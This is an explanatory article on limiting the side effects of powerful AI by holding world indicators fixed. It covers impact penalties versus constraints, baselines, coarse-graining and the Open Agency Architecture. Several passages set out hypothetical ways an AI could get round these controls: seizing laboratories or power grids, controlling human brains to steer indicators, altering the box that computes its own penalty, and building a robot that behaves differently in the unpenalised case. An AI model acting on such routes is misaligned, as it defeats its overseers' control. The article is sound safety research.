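# Holding World Indicators Fixed to Limit the Side Effects of Powerful AI

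## What it means to hold world indicators fixed

Holding world indicators fixed is a proposed way to limit a powerful AI's effects on the world beyond its assigned task. The AI's designers choose observable quantities, such as a country's GDP, its death rate, the air pressure over a city or the electricity a region uses. They then penalise or forbid any plan that would change those quantities from what they would otherwise be. AI safety researchers have discussed versions of the idea since at least 2012, mostly under the headings "low impact" and "side effects".

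Suppose someone tells an AI to cure a patient's cancer. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body would also get rid of the cancer. A weak system will look for compounds that attack cancer cells, because it can do little else. A much stronger one can meet the literal goal in many more ways, and the designer has to rule out the harmful ones one at a time: don't kill anyone, don't cause deaths by accident, don't imprison people, don't make them miserable. As the system becomes more powerful, it can do more things that the existing rules don't cover, so the list keeps growing and nobody can say when it is complete. Armstrong and Levinstein propose limiting the amount of change the AI causes instead of listing harms. An AI built that way would kill some cancer cells and otherwise do nothing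 disruptive.

The *task* is the change the designer asked for, here the patient's recovery. A *side effect* is any other change the AI causes, whether harmful, harmless or welcome. An *indicator* is an observable quantity in the world that the designer wants the AI to leave unchanged. An *impact measure* is a number that represents how much an AI's action changes the world. Adding up how much each indicator has changed gives one kind of impact measure, but some impact measures use no indicators.

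### The 2016 framing

Much of the later work starts from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which lists side effects among five practical research problems. Its example is a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way, and since the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for knocking over the vase, but would then need similar penalties for damaging the electrical sockets, the walls and whatever else the room contains.

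"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" attributes side effects to what the objective omits. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so a system that maximises it will accept major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny advantage at the task. The paper suggests that the designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". It also favours a general solution over task-by-task fixes, because very different jobs have similar side effects. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

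*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides a goal into a task part and an environment part. Designers usually get the task part roughly right, since the task is why they built the system. The environment part has to cover everything else that could happen, and an impact measure is a coarse substitute for it.

The substitution rests on the assumption that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so an arbitrary large change is more likely to hurt than to help. That is plausible on average but false in particular cases, because the current world also includes harms such as cancer. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that finds a costless way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its other work. A penalty on impact would discourage it from doing so. Amodei and colleagues concede that nobody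 needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

### Penalties and constraints

Given an impact measure R, a designer can use it in two ways. A *penalty* makes impact a cost that the AI trades against success. Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's overall score as

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where u is the score for the task and μ, the *penalty weight*, sets how much a unit of impact costs relative to success (other papers write λ or β). The AI picks the plan with the highest U. They put a ceiling on u, one that is not too hard to get near, and no ceiling on R. Without the ceiling on u, a large enough gain at the task could pay for any amount of impact. With it, and if doing nothing scores zero on both counts, a plan whose R exceeds the ceiling divided by μ always loses to doing nothing.

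A *constraint* is a limit that the AI may not cross:

$$\text{maximise } u \quad \text{subject to} \quad R \le \varepsilon.$$

The AI rejects any plan whose impact exceeds the limit ε, however well the plan does the task. It chooses among the remaining plans by u alone, so it has no reason to reduce its impact further once it is under the limit.

The argument for penalties is that they are more flexible than constraints. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that could save a little time by walking through a vase with an agent that has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, so a constraint against irreversible change would forbid the omelette no matter how much anybody wanted it. A penalty of the right size would let the agent make the omelette, because the reward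 is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but would still deter it from breaking the vase to save a few seconds.

A penalty of the right size may not exist. Suppose the AI has three made-up plans for the cure. Doing nothing has u = 0 and R = 0, a modest programme in one hospital has u = 6 and R = 3, and seizing every laboratory in the region has u = 10 and R = 4. Under the constraint R ≤ 3, the AI chooses the modest programme. Under a penalty, the modest programme scores 6 − 3μ, which beats the seizure only when μ is above 4 and beats doing nothing only when μ is below 2, so no value of μ makes the AI choose it. If a designer starts with a high μ and lowers it cautiously, the AI stays idle until μ reaches 2.5, and just below that it seizes the laboratories.

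Armstrong and Levinstein warned of such a jump. They noted that a designer might spend a million steps lowering μ through the range where the AI does nothing, and the next step might land in the dangerous range. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, explain one way this can happen. They write about training neural networks, but the algebra is the same. If the trade-off between the two quantities is convex, some penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, gives the same answer as the constraint. If the trade-off is not convex, as is the case around the modest programme, there may be no such weight.

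They also complain that penalty weights weaken accountability. A limit has the same units as the thing it limits, and anyone can check whether the system met it. Lowering a penalty weight, which has no meaning by itself, relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning.

This does not make constraints safe, because somebody still has to choose ε, and Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that a good value always exists. The mere news that an AI had done something might spread and change economic policy or later AI development. In that case, any limit loose enough to permit useful work would also permit a large impact.

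Current practice mixes constraints and penalties. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires an agreed scope for autonomous work. The scope is a constraint, because the model may not exceed it even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. In the document's example of a business trip, the scope includes a total budget of $4,000. Within the scope, the model should minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this guidance as a set of considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly and well, so it works like a penalty, though without a formula. The effects OpenAI has in mind are purchases, emails and deleted files, which are much smaller in scale than changes in national death rates.

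### Three baselines

Measuring change requires a point of comparison, which the literature calls a *baseline*. The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the AI began. The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would have been if the AI had never acted. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the AI did nothing from the present step on, with everything it has already done left in place.

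These can differ widely on a single indicator. Suppose a country has 10 million people and its population would grow by 1% a year without the AI. The AI treats a disease there for two years and prevents 20,000 deaths each year. If it stopped, new patients would no longer benefit. At the end of the second year, the population is 10,241,200.

| Baseline | Population under the baseline | Change counted |
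|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10,000,000 | 241,200 |
| Inaction | 10,201,000 | 40,200 |
| Stepwise inaction, second year | 10,221,200 | 20,000 |

Most of the change in the top row was not caused by the AI. If the AI had done nothing for both years, its impact measured against the starting-state baseline would still have been 201,000 people, and it could have lowered that figure only by stopping population growth. Amodei and colleagues called this baseline very naive because it gives an AI a reason to resist natural change and the actions of other people.

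The inaction baseline subtracts the growth that would have happened anyway. But it still counts the people the cure saved every year, which gives the AI a reason to undo the good it did. The stepwise baseline removes that reason by counting each year's effect only once, in the year the AI causes it.

The stepwise version also has problems. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will fall and break some steps later. By then the baseline also includes the vase on the belt, so the vase breaks in both worlds and comparing them shows no difference. They propose running both worlds forward with no further action by the agent and comparing what happens in each. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a highway, where the baseline world, in which the AI stops acting, probably contains a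 crash.

"Never acted" can also be defined in different ways. Krakovna and colleagues use an agent that is present but does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein use a world in which the AI never came on at all. To make that world well defined, they suggest sending the start signal down a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the futures it expects if the signal got through with those it expects if the gas blocked it. The two definitions can differ in their results because people may react to an AI that merely exists.

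How the designers describe the indicator also matters. If they track the growth rate instead of the head count, the starting-state and inaction baselines are both 1%. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about a spinning fan in a room, which is either constant or constantly changing depending on how the designer represents it.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that work on side effects uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard of good performance. In the cancer case, for example, the baseline is a world where the patient is still ill.

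### Why "change nothing else" cannot be literal

It would be simpler to tell the AI to do its task and leave everything else exactly as it was. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) recall a well-known problem of this form, which they credit to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: make an AI put two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate and do nothing else.

No action meets that standard. Yudkowsky writes in the undated article *low impact* that twitching a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that eventually exert a tiny force on atoms across the galaxy. Armstrong writes in the 2012 post *The mathematics of reduced impact* that if a plant in his back garden had been a different species, the atoms in the sun would be in different positions within eight minutes.

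If the impact measure only registers whether each thing has changed, every action gets the same maximum penalty. Subtracting the same number from every plan's score doesn't change how the plans rank, so the AI behaves as though it had no penalty. A constraint of zero change would instead forbid every action. Yudkowsky adds that the fault might stay hidden for a while. An AI with a crude model of cause and effect would predict that its actions leave most of the world unchanged, so the penalty would seem to work until the AI's understanding improved.

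Measuring the amount of physical change does not help much. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument in which an AI's work leaves the Earth very slightly unbalanced, so that over a billion years the planets drift far from their present orbits. The death of every human being would displace far less mass, so the measure would rank it as the less serious side effect.

Chaotic processes add another complication. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots for breakfast rather than biscuits, the voter's mood decides a tied election, and Alice takes office instead of Bob. They want this to count as low impact, since anything could have swung such a close vote, and they propose counting only changes that the AI could have predicted. Yudkowsky finds that worrying and asks whether an AI could then release poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. An indicator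 such as the death rate partly answers this concern, because an AI may be able to predict how many people would die without knowing which ones.

So any workable rule has to choose which changes count. With indicators, the designer picks N quantities φ₁ to φ_N, and two worlds that agree on all of them count as the same, wherever their atoms happen to be. One simple impact measure, close to a form that Naiff and Goel give, is the expected size of the largest gap on the list:

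$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \left|\varphi_i(\text{actual world}) - \varphi_i(\text{baseline world})\right|\right].$$

Somebody must also put the quantities on a common scale, since GDP is measured in dollars and air pressure in pascals. Choosing that scale means judging how large a change in GDP matters as much as a given change in air pressure.

Researchers disagree about which indicators to hold fixed. Some would track a huge and varied set, so that an AI could hardly do anything large without disturbing some of them. Others would protect options by measuring how much an action changes which states of the world remain reachable (relative reachability) or which other goals the AI could still achieve (attainable utility preservation, or AUP). A third group argues that only human values distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so designers must specify what matters or have the AI learn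 it.

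## The case for watching a very large number of indicators

Stuart Armstrong made the main early proposal for holding indicators fixed. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), he remarks that if a superintelligent AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips, that goal is the most important fact anyone could know about the future, and the name of the next US president hardly matters. But learning whether a low-impact AI exists should barely change anyone's forecast.

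This suggests measuring the AI's impact by forecasting the world with it and without it, and seeing how far apart the two forecasts are. The designers then have to decide which features of the world the forecasts should cover.

### Which indicators

The indicators suggested in the 2012 post include the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage flowing through every city, ticket prices for travelling circuses, the amount of pesticide strawberry growers use, and the number of captioned cat pictures people view each minute. Armstrong and Levinstein, who wrote their paper in 2015 and posted it in 2017, add the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They call the method "twenty billion questions" and think a superintelligent AI would require millions of indicators, if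 not billions.

The indicators are deliberately varied because designers can't foresee how a much cleverer system would misbehave, but they can guess that large-scale misbehaviour would disturb many things. For example, taking over a country requires energy, materials, money and the cooperation or defeat of many people. Some indicator ought to move, even if nobody could predict which one, and the AI would have to keep all of them steady at once.

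Armstrong contrasted this with trying to word a perfect wish. People who wish for immortality know what they want but struggle to define "life", and the definition grows as they think of exceptions. The concentration of iron in the upper atmosphere is much easier to define, because that takes some physics and a notion of position but no account of human values. The designer doesn't have to explain how a million such quantities protect anybody, since each one only has to be something a misbehaving AI would probably disturb.

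The indicators can be defined loosely. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest defining the Shanghai closing numbers as whatever signal comes down a particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire would carry blanks or noise. This does no harm, because the same definition applies to the forecasts with and without the AI.

The AI's own electricity use is a bad indicator because it depends on whether the AI is on, so including it would penalise every plan. A whole county's electricity use is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Armstrong also wanted indicators that react unpredictably to small disturbances and predictably to large ones. The Dow Jones average might not qualify, because an AI might foresee that its first success would raise the share price of the company that built it, and it could then avoid the penalty only by doing nothing.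 The volatility of the index might work better, because the AI's success would probably not shift it in a direction the AI could foresee.

Another advantage Naiff and Goel identify is that indicators describe the state of the world, so a change counts no matter who caused it. Some rival measures track what the AI itself can do, and an AI can get around a limit on its own power by building a second AI or persuading a person to act for it.

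### From two forecasts to one number

The forecast without the AI depends on the unreliable wire. Let X be the event that the start signal gets through the gas and switches the AI on, and ¬X the event that the gas blocks it. The designers want X to be almost certain, because they built the AI to use it. The comparison still works, because the probability of something given ¬X has a definite value as long as ¬X is possible, however unlikely.

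In the 2012 version, the wire carries the source code of a "disciple" AI that will do the work. Writing that code is the only action a "master" AI can take. If the wire erases the code, the disciple never exists. The master therefore has to weigh everything the disciple might do before any of it happens.

People's reactions complicate this experiment. If the signal fails, they will probably try again. The world without the AI would then contain an AI after all, perhaps an identical one, and the two forecasts could agree even if both were terrible. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting separate techniques to make the AI leave later attempts out of its calculation. They also recommend putting the AI in a sealed box so that nobody can see whether it's on. The purpose of the box is to remove the differences that people's reactions to a working AI would cause, not to contain the AI. Any remaining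 difference then comes from what the AI does.

Comparing the two forecasts one world at a time would fail. A complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running in it, so every world has zero probability under either X or ¬X. The forecasts would have no world in common, even if the AI did nothing. For the same reason, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is infinite.

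The remedy is to compare groups of worlds whose indicators agree, which Armstrong calls *coarse-graining*. For each world w, let V_w be the list of values that the indicators take there, with continuous quantities such as air pressure sorted into bins. Two worlds v and w belong to the same cell when

$$V_v = V_w.$$

A world with the AI and a world without it can now share a cell. The number of cells grows very fast with the number of indicators. With two bins per indicator, about 270 indicators give more cells than the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

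Armstrong and Levinstein then define impact as the largest gap between the two forecasts on any cell:

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

The AI's plan affects only the first probability. R is zero if every cell is as likely under the plan as it would have been with the AI off. The AI's overall score is still u − μR.

With this formula, u must have an upper limit. Armstrong and Levinstein want R to be unbounded, but a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so here the penalty can't exceed μ. An AI that earned a point for every paperclip would accept that penalty and convert the planet into paperclips. Armstrong's 2012 example is a paperclip maker whose score rises with each paperclip only up to a thousand. Running the factory normally would earn nearly the maximum score, and taking over the world would only make the AI a little surer that the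 thousand paperclips exist. If that raised u from 0.99 to almost 1, a penalty slightly above 0.01 would outweigh the gain.

### Why nobody has to take the measurements

The indicators only define the cells, and the AI estimates R from its own beliefs while choosing a plan. A list of billions of indicators is therefore more practical than it sounds, since no one has to install instruments or read the values. But the penalty then depends on the AI's beliefs, which an AI might tamper with.

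The AI's ignorance is useful here. Suppose it knows that its activity will stir the air enough to change where the next hurricane strikes, but it can't predict where. If there are 100 equally likely places, each has a probability of 0.01 whether the AI is on or off, so the gap is zero. The 2012 post requires estimating each probability separately and then subtracting. If the AI instead imagined pairs of specific outcomes, one with it on and one with it off, the places would differ 99 times in 100, and it would conclude that its impact was enormous.

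The effects of a plan to take over the world are harder to mistake for noise, because the AI must be able to predict roughly what the plan will achieve. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore expect the penalty to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

Armstrong did not want to average the indicators, because a single abnormal one can signal a serious problem even when the rest look normal. Coarse-graining avoids averaging by putting two worlds in different cells if they differ on even one indicator. Armstrong applied the same reasoning to time, so that the worst moment would set the penalty. Otherwise an AI could seize the world with nanotechnology and then rearrange everything to match the forecast. Taking the maximum over all future time may be too strict, though, because people will use the AI for something, and that will change the distant future. One reader suggested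 giving later moments less weight, for instance by a factor of e⁻ᵗ.

Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an extremely powerful AI could take control and set the indicators to any values it liked. The penalty therefore has to deter an AI from taking the first steps towards control, while those steps would still disturb some of the indicators. Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that a large penalty on change would itself push an AI to exert a great deal of power.

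The paper also describes ways to measure impact without a list of indicators. If no record shows whether a particular person lived in 19th-century London, that person probably had little impact. Similarly, an AI could imagine a far better reasoner receiving random pieces of data about the world 50 years from now. The more data that reasoner would need to tell whether the AI had been on, the lower the AI's impact. This approach avoids choosing indicators, but it is much harder for people to inspect than a list.

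### A worked example

In a simple example, a single indicator has two bins, "normal" and "abnormal". If the AI is off, the indicator reads normal with probability 0.95. A modest plan completes most of the task and lowers that probability to 0.94. A sweeping plan completes all of it and lowers the probability to 0.60. The penalty weight μ is 5.

| Plan | Probability of "normal" | R | u | Score, u − 5R |
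|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Sweeping | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1 | −0.75 |

The AI chooses the modest plan. The sweeping plan is better at the task by 0.2, but its extra impact costs 1.7.

The designers have plenty of room for error in this case. The modest plan beats the sweeping one when μ is above about 0.59, and it beats doing nothing when μ is below 80. Someone who started μ at 1,000 and lowered it slowly would see the AI begin the modest plan just below 80 and could stop there.

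With more indicators, the maximum in the formula can make the penalty too small. Suppose there are 20 independent indicators, and each is equally likely to read high or low if the AI is off. That makes 1,048,576 cells, each with a probability of about one in a million. Now suppose a sweeping plan raises each indicator's probability of reading high to 0.6. The cell it affects most is the one where all 20 read high, and the probability of that cell rises to only about 0.00004. With μ at 5, the penalty for disturbing every indicator would be about 0.0002.

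A formula in the 2012 post works better because it adds up the gaps over all the cells. In the same example, the total is about 0.69, so the penalty is above 3 when μ is 5. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could also work. Another remedy is to make the bins so wide that, when the AI is off, most of the probability falls in the one cell where every indicator is normal. But an AI can then move an indicator a long way within its bin without any penalty.

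### The temperature of Venus

In 2017, after a conversation with Victoria Krakovna, Armstrong distinguished an AI with low impact from an AI with low side effects. Designers might start from the same list of indicators for either goal, but they should weight the indicators differently.

Suppose the average surface temperature of Venus rises by one degree while an AI is curing cancer. Someone who wants to avoid harmful side effects can ignore this, because nobody lives on Venus and almost everybody would accept slightly different weather there in exchange for the cure. For a designer who wants low impact, the warming is a disaster, because only an immensely powerful AI could heat something so massive and far away. If the AI has done that, the attempt to limit it has already failed. Armstrong concludes that a low-impact AI should probably give the temperature of Venus more weight than anything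 human or anything on Earth.

An indicator can therefore be worthless to people and still be useful as an alarm. It makes a good alarm if harmless plans almost never move it and dangerous plans often do. The number of patients on cancer wards is a poor alarm, even though people care about it a great deal, because any cure would change it.

When the AI predicts that a plan would warm Venus, the predicted penalty lowers the plan's score, and the AI picks a different plan. If the penalty works, people may never learn that the AI considered the first plan.

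Armstrong's two kinds of AI also differ in whether they can reach their baseline. A low-impact AI can always match its baseline by doing nothing. The baseline for an AI with low side effects might be a world with no cancer and no terrible consequences, but perhaps no available plan leads there. If so, the AI has to choose among worlds that all fall short in some way, and people may not like its choice. In Armstrong's example, the AI takes control of every human brain. This moves a few indicators away from the baseline, such as the amount of metal in people's heads, but the AI can then direct everyone's behaviour to bring the rest of the world close to it.

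Naiff and Goel give a related reason for watching things that nobody values for themselves. If the Moon disappeared, people would call that a large impact even if they cared nothing about the Moon, because the loss would affect so much that they do care about. Naiff and Goel also expect people to agree more about impact than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act, but not on whether it was good. Where people disagree about impact, a designer can err on the side of safety by counting an act as high-impact if anyone thinks it is, though this would prevent some useful work.

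By 2019 Armstrong had become more doubtful that a purely formal measure could define low impact. *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* describes an AI with four possible outputs, three of which turn on a coloured light and one of which starts a nuclear war. Its developers call it a low-impact AI. It obviously isn't, but Armstrong asks why this is obvious. Someone could write a scoring rule that cares only about whether a yellow light comes on in a certain room. Under that rule, starting the war has a low impact and turning on the yellow light has a very high one.

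This rule is obviously stupid, but rejecting it takes some human judgement about what matters. Armstrong says most attempts to define low impact, "including my own attempts", also need such judgement. Somebody has to decide, for example, that breaking a vase is important and that disturbing the air currents around it is not. A commenter objected that an AI's own way of dividing up the world might exclude silly rules like the one about the light. Armstrong disagreed, based on his experience of many failures, and came to regard choosing what matters as much harder than the rest of the problem. He still thinks it is strictly easier than writing down human values, because people with very different morals would agree about the vase.

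This qualifies the Venus argument but doesn't refute it. Whether a dangerous AI would be likely to warm Venus is a factual question that can be answered without a theory of value, but deciding which AIs to call dangerous requires some judgement about what people want to keep.

### Getting useful work from a low-impact AI

If the penalty worked perfectly, the AI might be useless. Armstrong and Levinstein want a low *negative* impact, but they can't say in advance what all the negative effects would be. They can usually describe the positive effect much better, so most of their methods make some kind of exception for it.

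Reducing the penalty weight μ step by step worked in the example above because the modest plan changed the indicator very little. Publicity could bring back the sudden jump from idleness to danger. If news of the AI's success lowered the probability of "normal" to 0.65 even under the modest plan, that plan's R would be 0.30. The AI would then stay idle until μ fell to about 2.86, when it would adopt the sweeping plan.

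**Exempting a message.** In *Reduced impact AI* (2013), Armstrong imagines a comet on course for Earth and a giant laser on the Moon that could vaporise it, but nobody has enough data to aim the laser. An AI that is free to move around, and whose only goal is to save all humans, has to supply the coordinates and then switch itself off. Saving the planet is about as large an impact as possible, so the impact penalty would normally prevent it.

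Armstrong's answer is to let the AI affect the future through one output message, O, and by no other route. In the notation of the 2017 paper, the penalty becomes

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O) \right|.$$

Both forecasts are now conditional on the message, so its effects appear in both and cancel out. If the AI also escapes and starts to rearrange the world, the effects of that appear in only one forecast.

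The second term requires a world in which the AI was off and the message came out anyway. Armstrong supposes that when the signal fails, the output wire is connected to a noisy gas, whose random fluctuations type something. They would almost never type the right coordinates, but we can still condition on an extremely unlikely event. Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that anyone who saw a sensible message would suspect that the AI had been turned on in some other way, perhaps by a stray cosmic ray. So the condition has to specify that the gas typed the message.

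The exemption does not make the message itself safe. An AI that can write anything can do great harm through what people do after reading it, so the designers must restrict the message separately, for instance to a pair of coordinates. Armstrong called the result a "no back channels for action" AI rather than a truly low-impact one, and considered applying a smaller penalty to effects through the channel. Some tasks need no channel. For example, if a steady stream of paperclips passes through the AI's room and nobody keeps careful count, the AI can add a few and no one could tell later.

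A coherent message from the box would also reveal that an AI is at work. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest putting another source of sensible messages in the box, such as a person or a chatbot, which would answer if the AI stayed off. A coherent answer would then be no surprise. But the penalty would push the AI to imitate the person or chatbot perfectly, so the designers would gain nothing by using the AI.

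To improve on this, they make the exception for a result. Suppose the designers want the AI to recommend one of 1,000 stocks. If the AI is off, a random process recommends one instead. If the recommended stock later outperforms all the others, the designers make an announcement, A, that the advice was good. The AI must have a low impact *given A*, so the world in which its advice succeeded must resemble a world in which a random pick happened to succeed.

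A has a probability of 1 in 1,000 with the AI off and perhaps 900 in 1,000 with it on. The AI has made a lucky but otherwise ordinary outcome likely, and Armstrong and Levinstein call it a "probability pump". They use A only as a sign of success in the world without the AI, where nobody has a reason to fake it. They don't tell the AI to bring about A, because it could do that by forcing someone to make the announcement.

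The method needs A to be reasonably likely without the AI. If A could hardly ever happen by chance, the few worlds where it did happen might be very peculiar, and resembling them would not be reassuring. This limits the AI to tasks that a random process could plausibly complete, such as picking the best of 1,000 stocks or the best of 1,000 drug candidates that chemists had already made. It rules out typing out a new cure for cancer, which a random process would almost never do.

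Armstrong proposed splitting the task between two AIs in *high impact from low impact* (2015), partly because an exempt output channel felt like cheating. In the example, an asteroid is approaching, and the laser needs an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate to hit it. The 2017 paper calls the two AIs Alice and Bob. Alice must give the correct x-coordinate and have a low impact, assuming Bob is off. If Bob is off, nobody supplies the right y-coordinate, so the laser misses and the asteroid hits no matter what Alice does. Giving the correct x-coordinate therefore changes almost nothing, and she gives it. Bob reasons the same way about y, so the laser gets both coordinates and destroys the asteroid.

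Alice doesn't have to believe anything false. Armstrong explains why in *Utility vs Probability*. If an AI can't influence an event, such as Bob being on, then doubling the AI's scores in the worlds where the event happens makes it act as if the odds of the event had doubled, though its beliefs stay the same. If the designers multiply those scores by zero instead, the AI ignores those worlds. So Alice can be almost certain that Bob is on and still choose her action entirely for the case where he is off.

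Eleven days later, in *high impact from low impact continued*, Armstrong described a critical flaw. Alice might build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else entirely if Bob is on. The penalty would not cover what the robot does when Bob is on, which is what would actually happen. Armstrong's tentative patch lowers Alice's score if her output reveals that Bob's status matters to her. The test is whether a hypothetical superintelligent observer, who sees everything she outputs but doesn't know this fact, could work it out.

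The 2017 paper describes a more general version of this difficulty. Alice may not learn a general idea of low impact from the case where Bob is off and apply it when he is on, as the designers might hope, because the rule "if Bob is off, nothing happens; if Bob is on, a nuclear war starts" also fits everything she could learn from the first case. People find that rule artificial, but nobody has an easy way to exclude every rule like it. Philosophers call this the problem of "grue", after Nelson Goodman's invented colour word for things that are green before a certain date and blue after it. The problem is harder if Alice and Bob are robots that can meet, because each has to act as if the other were off while looking straight at it.

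One reader also pointed out that Alice plans for a world where the asteroid hits, so she has no reason to avoid harms that would begin after the collision. She could run a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, for example, as long as none of her investors wanted their money back before the impact. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's 2017 post *Paper on reduced impact ideas*, questioned whether even "correct x-coordinate" is a safe goal. If people already have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the problem to a system that only does mathematics. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, it might find an unintended way for a coordinate to influence the world.

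The exempt message seems the most practical of these methods because it relies least on the AI's reasoning about other AIs. But most of the danger then lies in the message's content. The two-AI method is meant to control that content as well, but so far it works only when neither AI can observe or build anything.

### Problems that remain open

Armstrong and Levinstein end with a list of unsolved difficulties. The most general is that the AI may think of a loophole its designers missed. Careful analysis lowers that risk, but they have no proof that rules it out.

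A more specific worry is that the AI itself calculates R, using whatever part of its software estimates probabilities. If it rewrites that part, R may change too. The paper considers the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its later versions had the same commitment, but doesn't find it fully reassuring. If the designers carelessly define the estimate as "the output of that box over there", the AI can satisfy the definition by physically altering the box. Even a sound definition could fail if the AI changed the information processing that comes before the estimate.

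They also doubt that the goal would last. R is not a utility function, because it depends on the AI's own estimates of two hypothetical futures, whereas a utility function scores outcomes. They follow the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in arguing that an agent whose goal is not a utility function will try to change that goal if it can. They don't know what the new goal would be, or whether it would keep the low-impact part.

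Finally, many low-impact AIs could together have a large effect. If 50 AIs each follow a modest plan that lowers the earlier indicator's probability of reading normal by 0.01, together they bring it from 0.95 down to 0.45, a bigger change than the sweeping plan made. But each AI's own presence makes a difference of only 0.01, so each still scores 0.75.

This is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's 2012 suggestion that people might commit to running a million different reduced-impact AIs, so that news of any single success would matter less. That might ease the publicity problem, but it would make the accumulation much worse.

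The paper's remedy is to make each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. Indifference could stop several AIs from knowingly dividing a harmful plan among themselves. It doesn't help with the 50 modest plans, since an AI that ignores the other 49 still finds a difference of 0.01. In the asteroid case, indifference allows two low-impact AIs to have a large effect together. Armstrong and Levinstein call their remedy a patch and warn that people who keep patching an idea stop when they run out of objections, which may be well before the idea is safe.

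## Later versions: formal specifications and indicators kept in reserve

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty depends on the AI's own estimate of its impact. Two later proposals leave less of this assessment to the AI. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes under the name davidad, wants people to state in a formal language what a plan must not disturb, and a separate program to check a proof that the plan complies. Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, would leave some indicators out of the AI's goal, then use them to test its plan.

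### The Open Agency Architecture

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), davidad proposes separate systems for learning how the world works, making plans and carrying them out.

People and AI systems would first write a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the relevant parts of the world behave, at every level from quantum chemistry up to everyday objects. AI could draft most of it, but people would have to understand the result as well as scientists understand existing science. People would also write a *specification* of what a plan must achieve and avoid. A powerful AI in a sealed computing environment would then search for a plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification. In practice, the plan would be a smaller neural network that chooses actions, and it may be far too complicated for anyone to follow. People would only have to check the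 model and the specification, because a small, trusted program would check the proof.

No model of the world is exactly right, so davidad would use a set of models that differ wherever people are unsure, and the proof would have to hold in all of them. One reader restated this with the strawberry problem. The AI would have to prove that its plan very probably puts two identical strawberries on a plate "and has no other high-level effect", whichever model is true. "High-level" serves the same purpose as Armstrong's coarse-graining. Atoms may move in any way, provided nothing else changes among the model's top-level variables, which include the strawberries and plates.

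Davidad (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, describes how to score a plan for a task, which must be bounded, such as supplying clean water. Success can be a simple yes or no. Even then, an AI that maximises its probability of success is dangerous, because more power nearly always makes success slightly more certain. Armstrong's paperclip maker had the same problem. Davidad would therefore also cap the probability, at 98% for example, so that further certainty does not raise the score.

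Suppose a town's water pumps are failing. Repairing them would keep the water clean for a year with probability 0.985, and seizing the regional power grid as well would raise that to 0.999. The AI would seize the grid without the cap, but a cap of 0.98 gives both plans the same score, so it gains nothing by seizing the grid.

A tie is not good enough, since the AI might happen to find the grid plan first. So davidad adds a penalty for the distance between the course the world takes under the plan and the course it would take under the status quo. The list gives no formula, but one way to write the score is

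$$\text{score} = \min(p,\ 0.98) - \lambda D,$$

where p is the lowest probability of success in any of the models, D is the largest divergence in any of them, and λ is the penalty weight. If D is 0.1 for the repair and 0.6 for the grid plan, any positive λ favours the repair, however small it is. That is a real improvement on a penalty whose weight has to fall in a narrow range. But it depends on a harmless plan being able to reach the cap. If the repair had only a 0.90 chance of working, the grid plan would lead by 0.08 before the penalty, and λ would have to exceed 0.16.

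The score covers the whole course of events, including the AI's own actions. If it covered only the final state, an AI could take over every waterworks in the country for a month and then hand them back exactly as it found them, without penalty.

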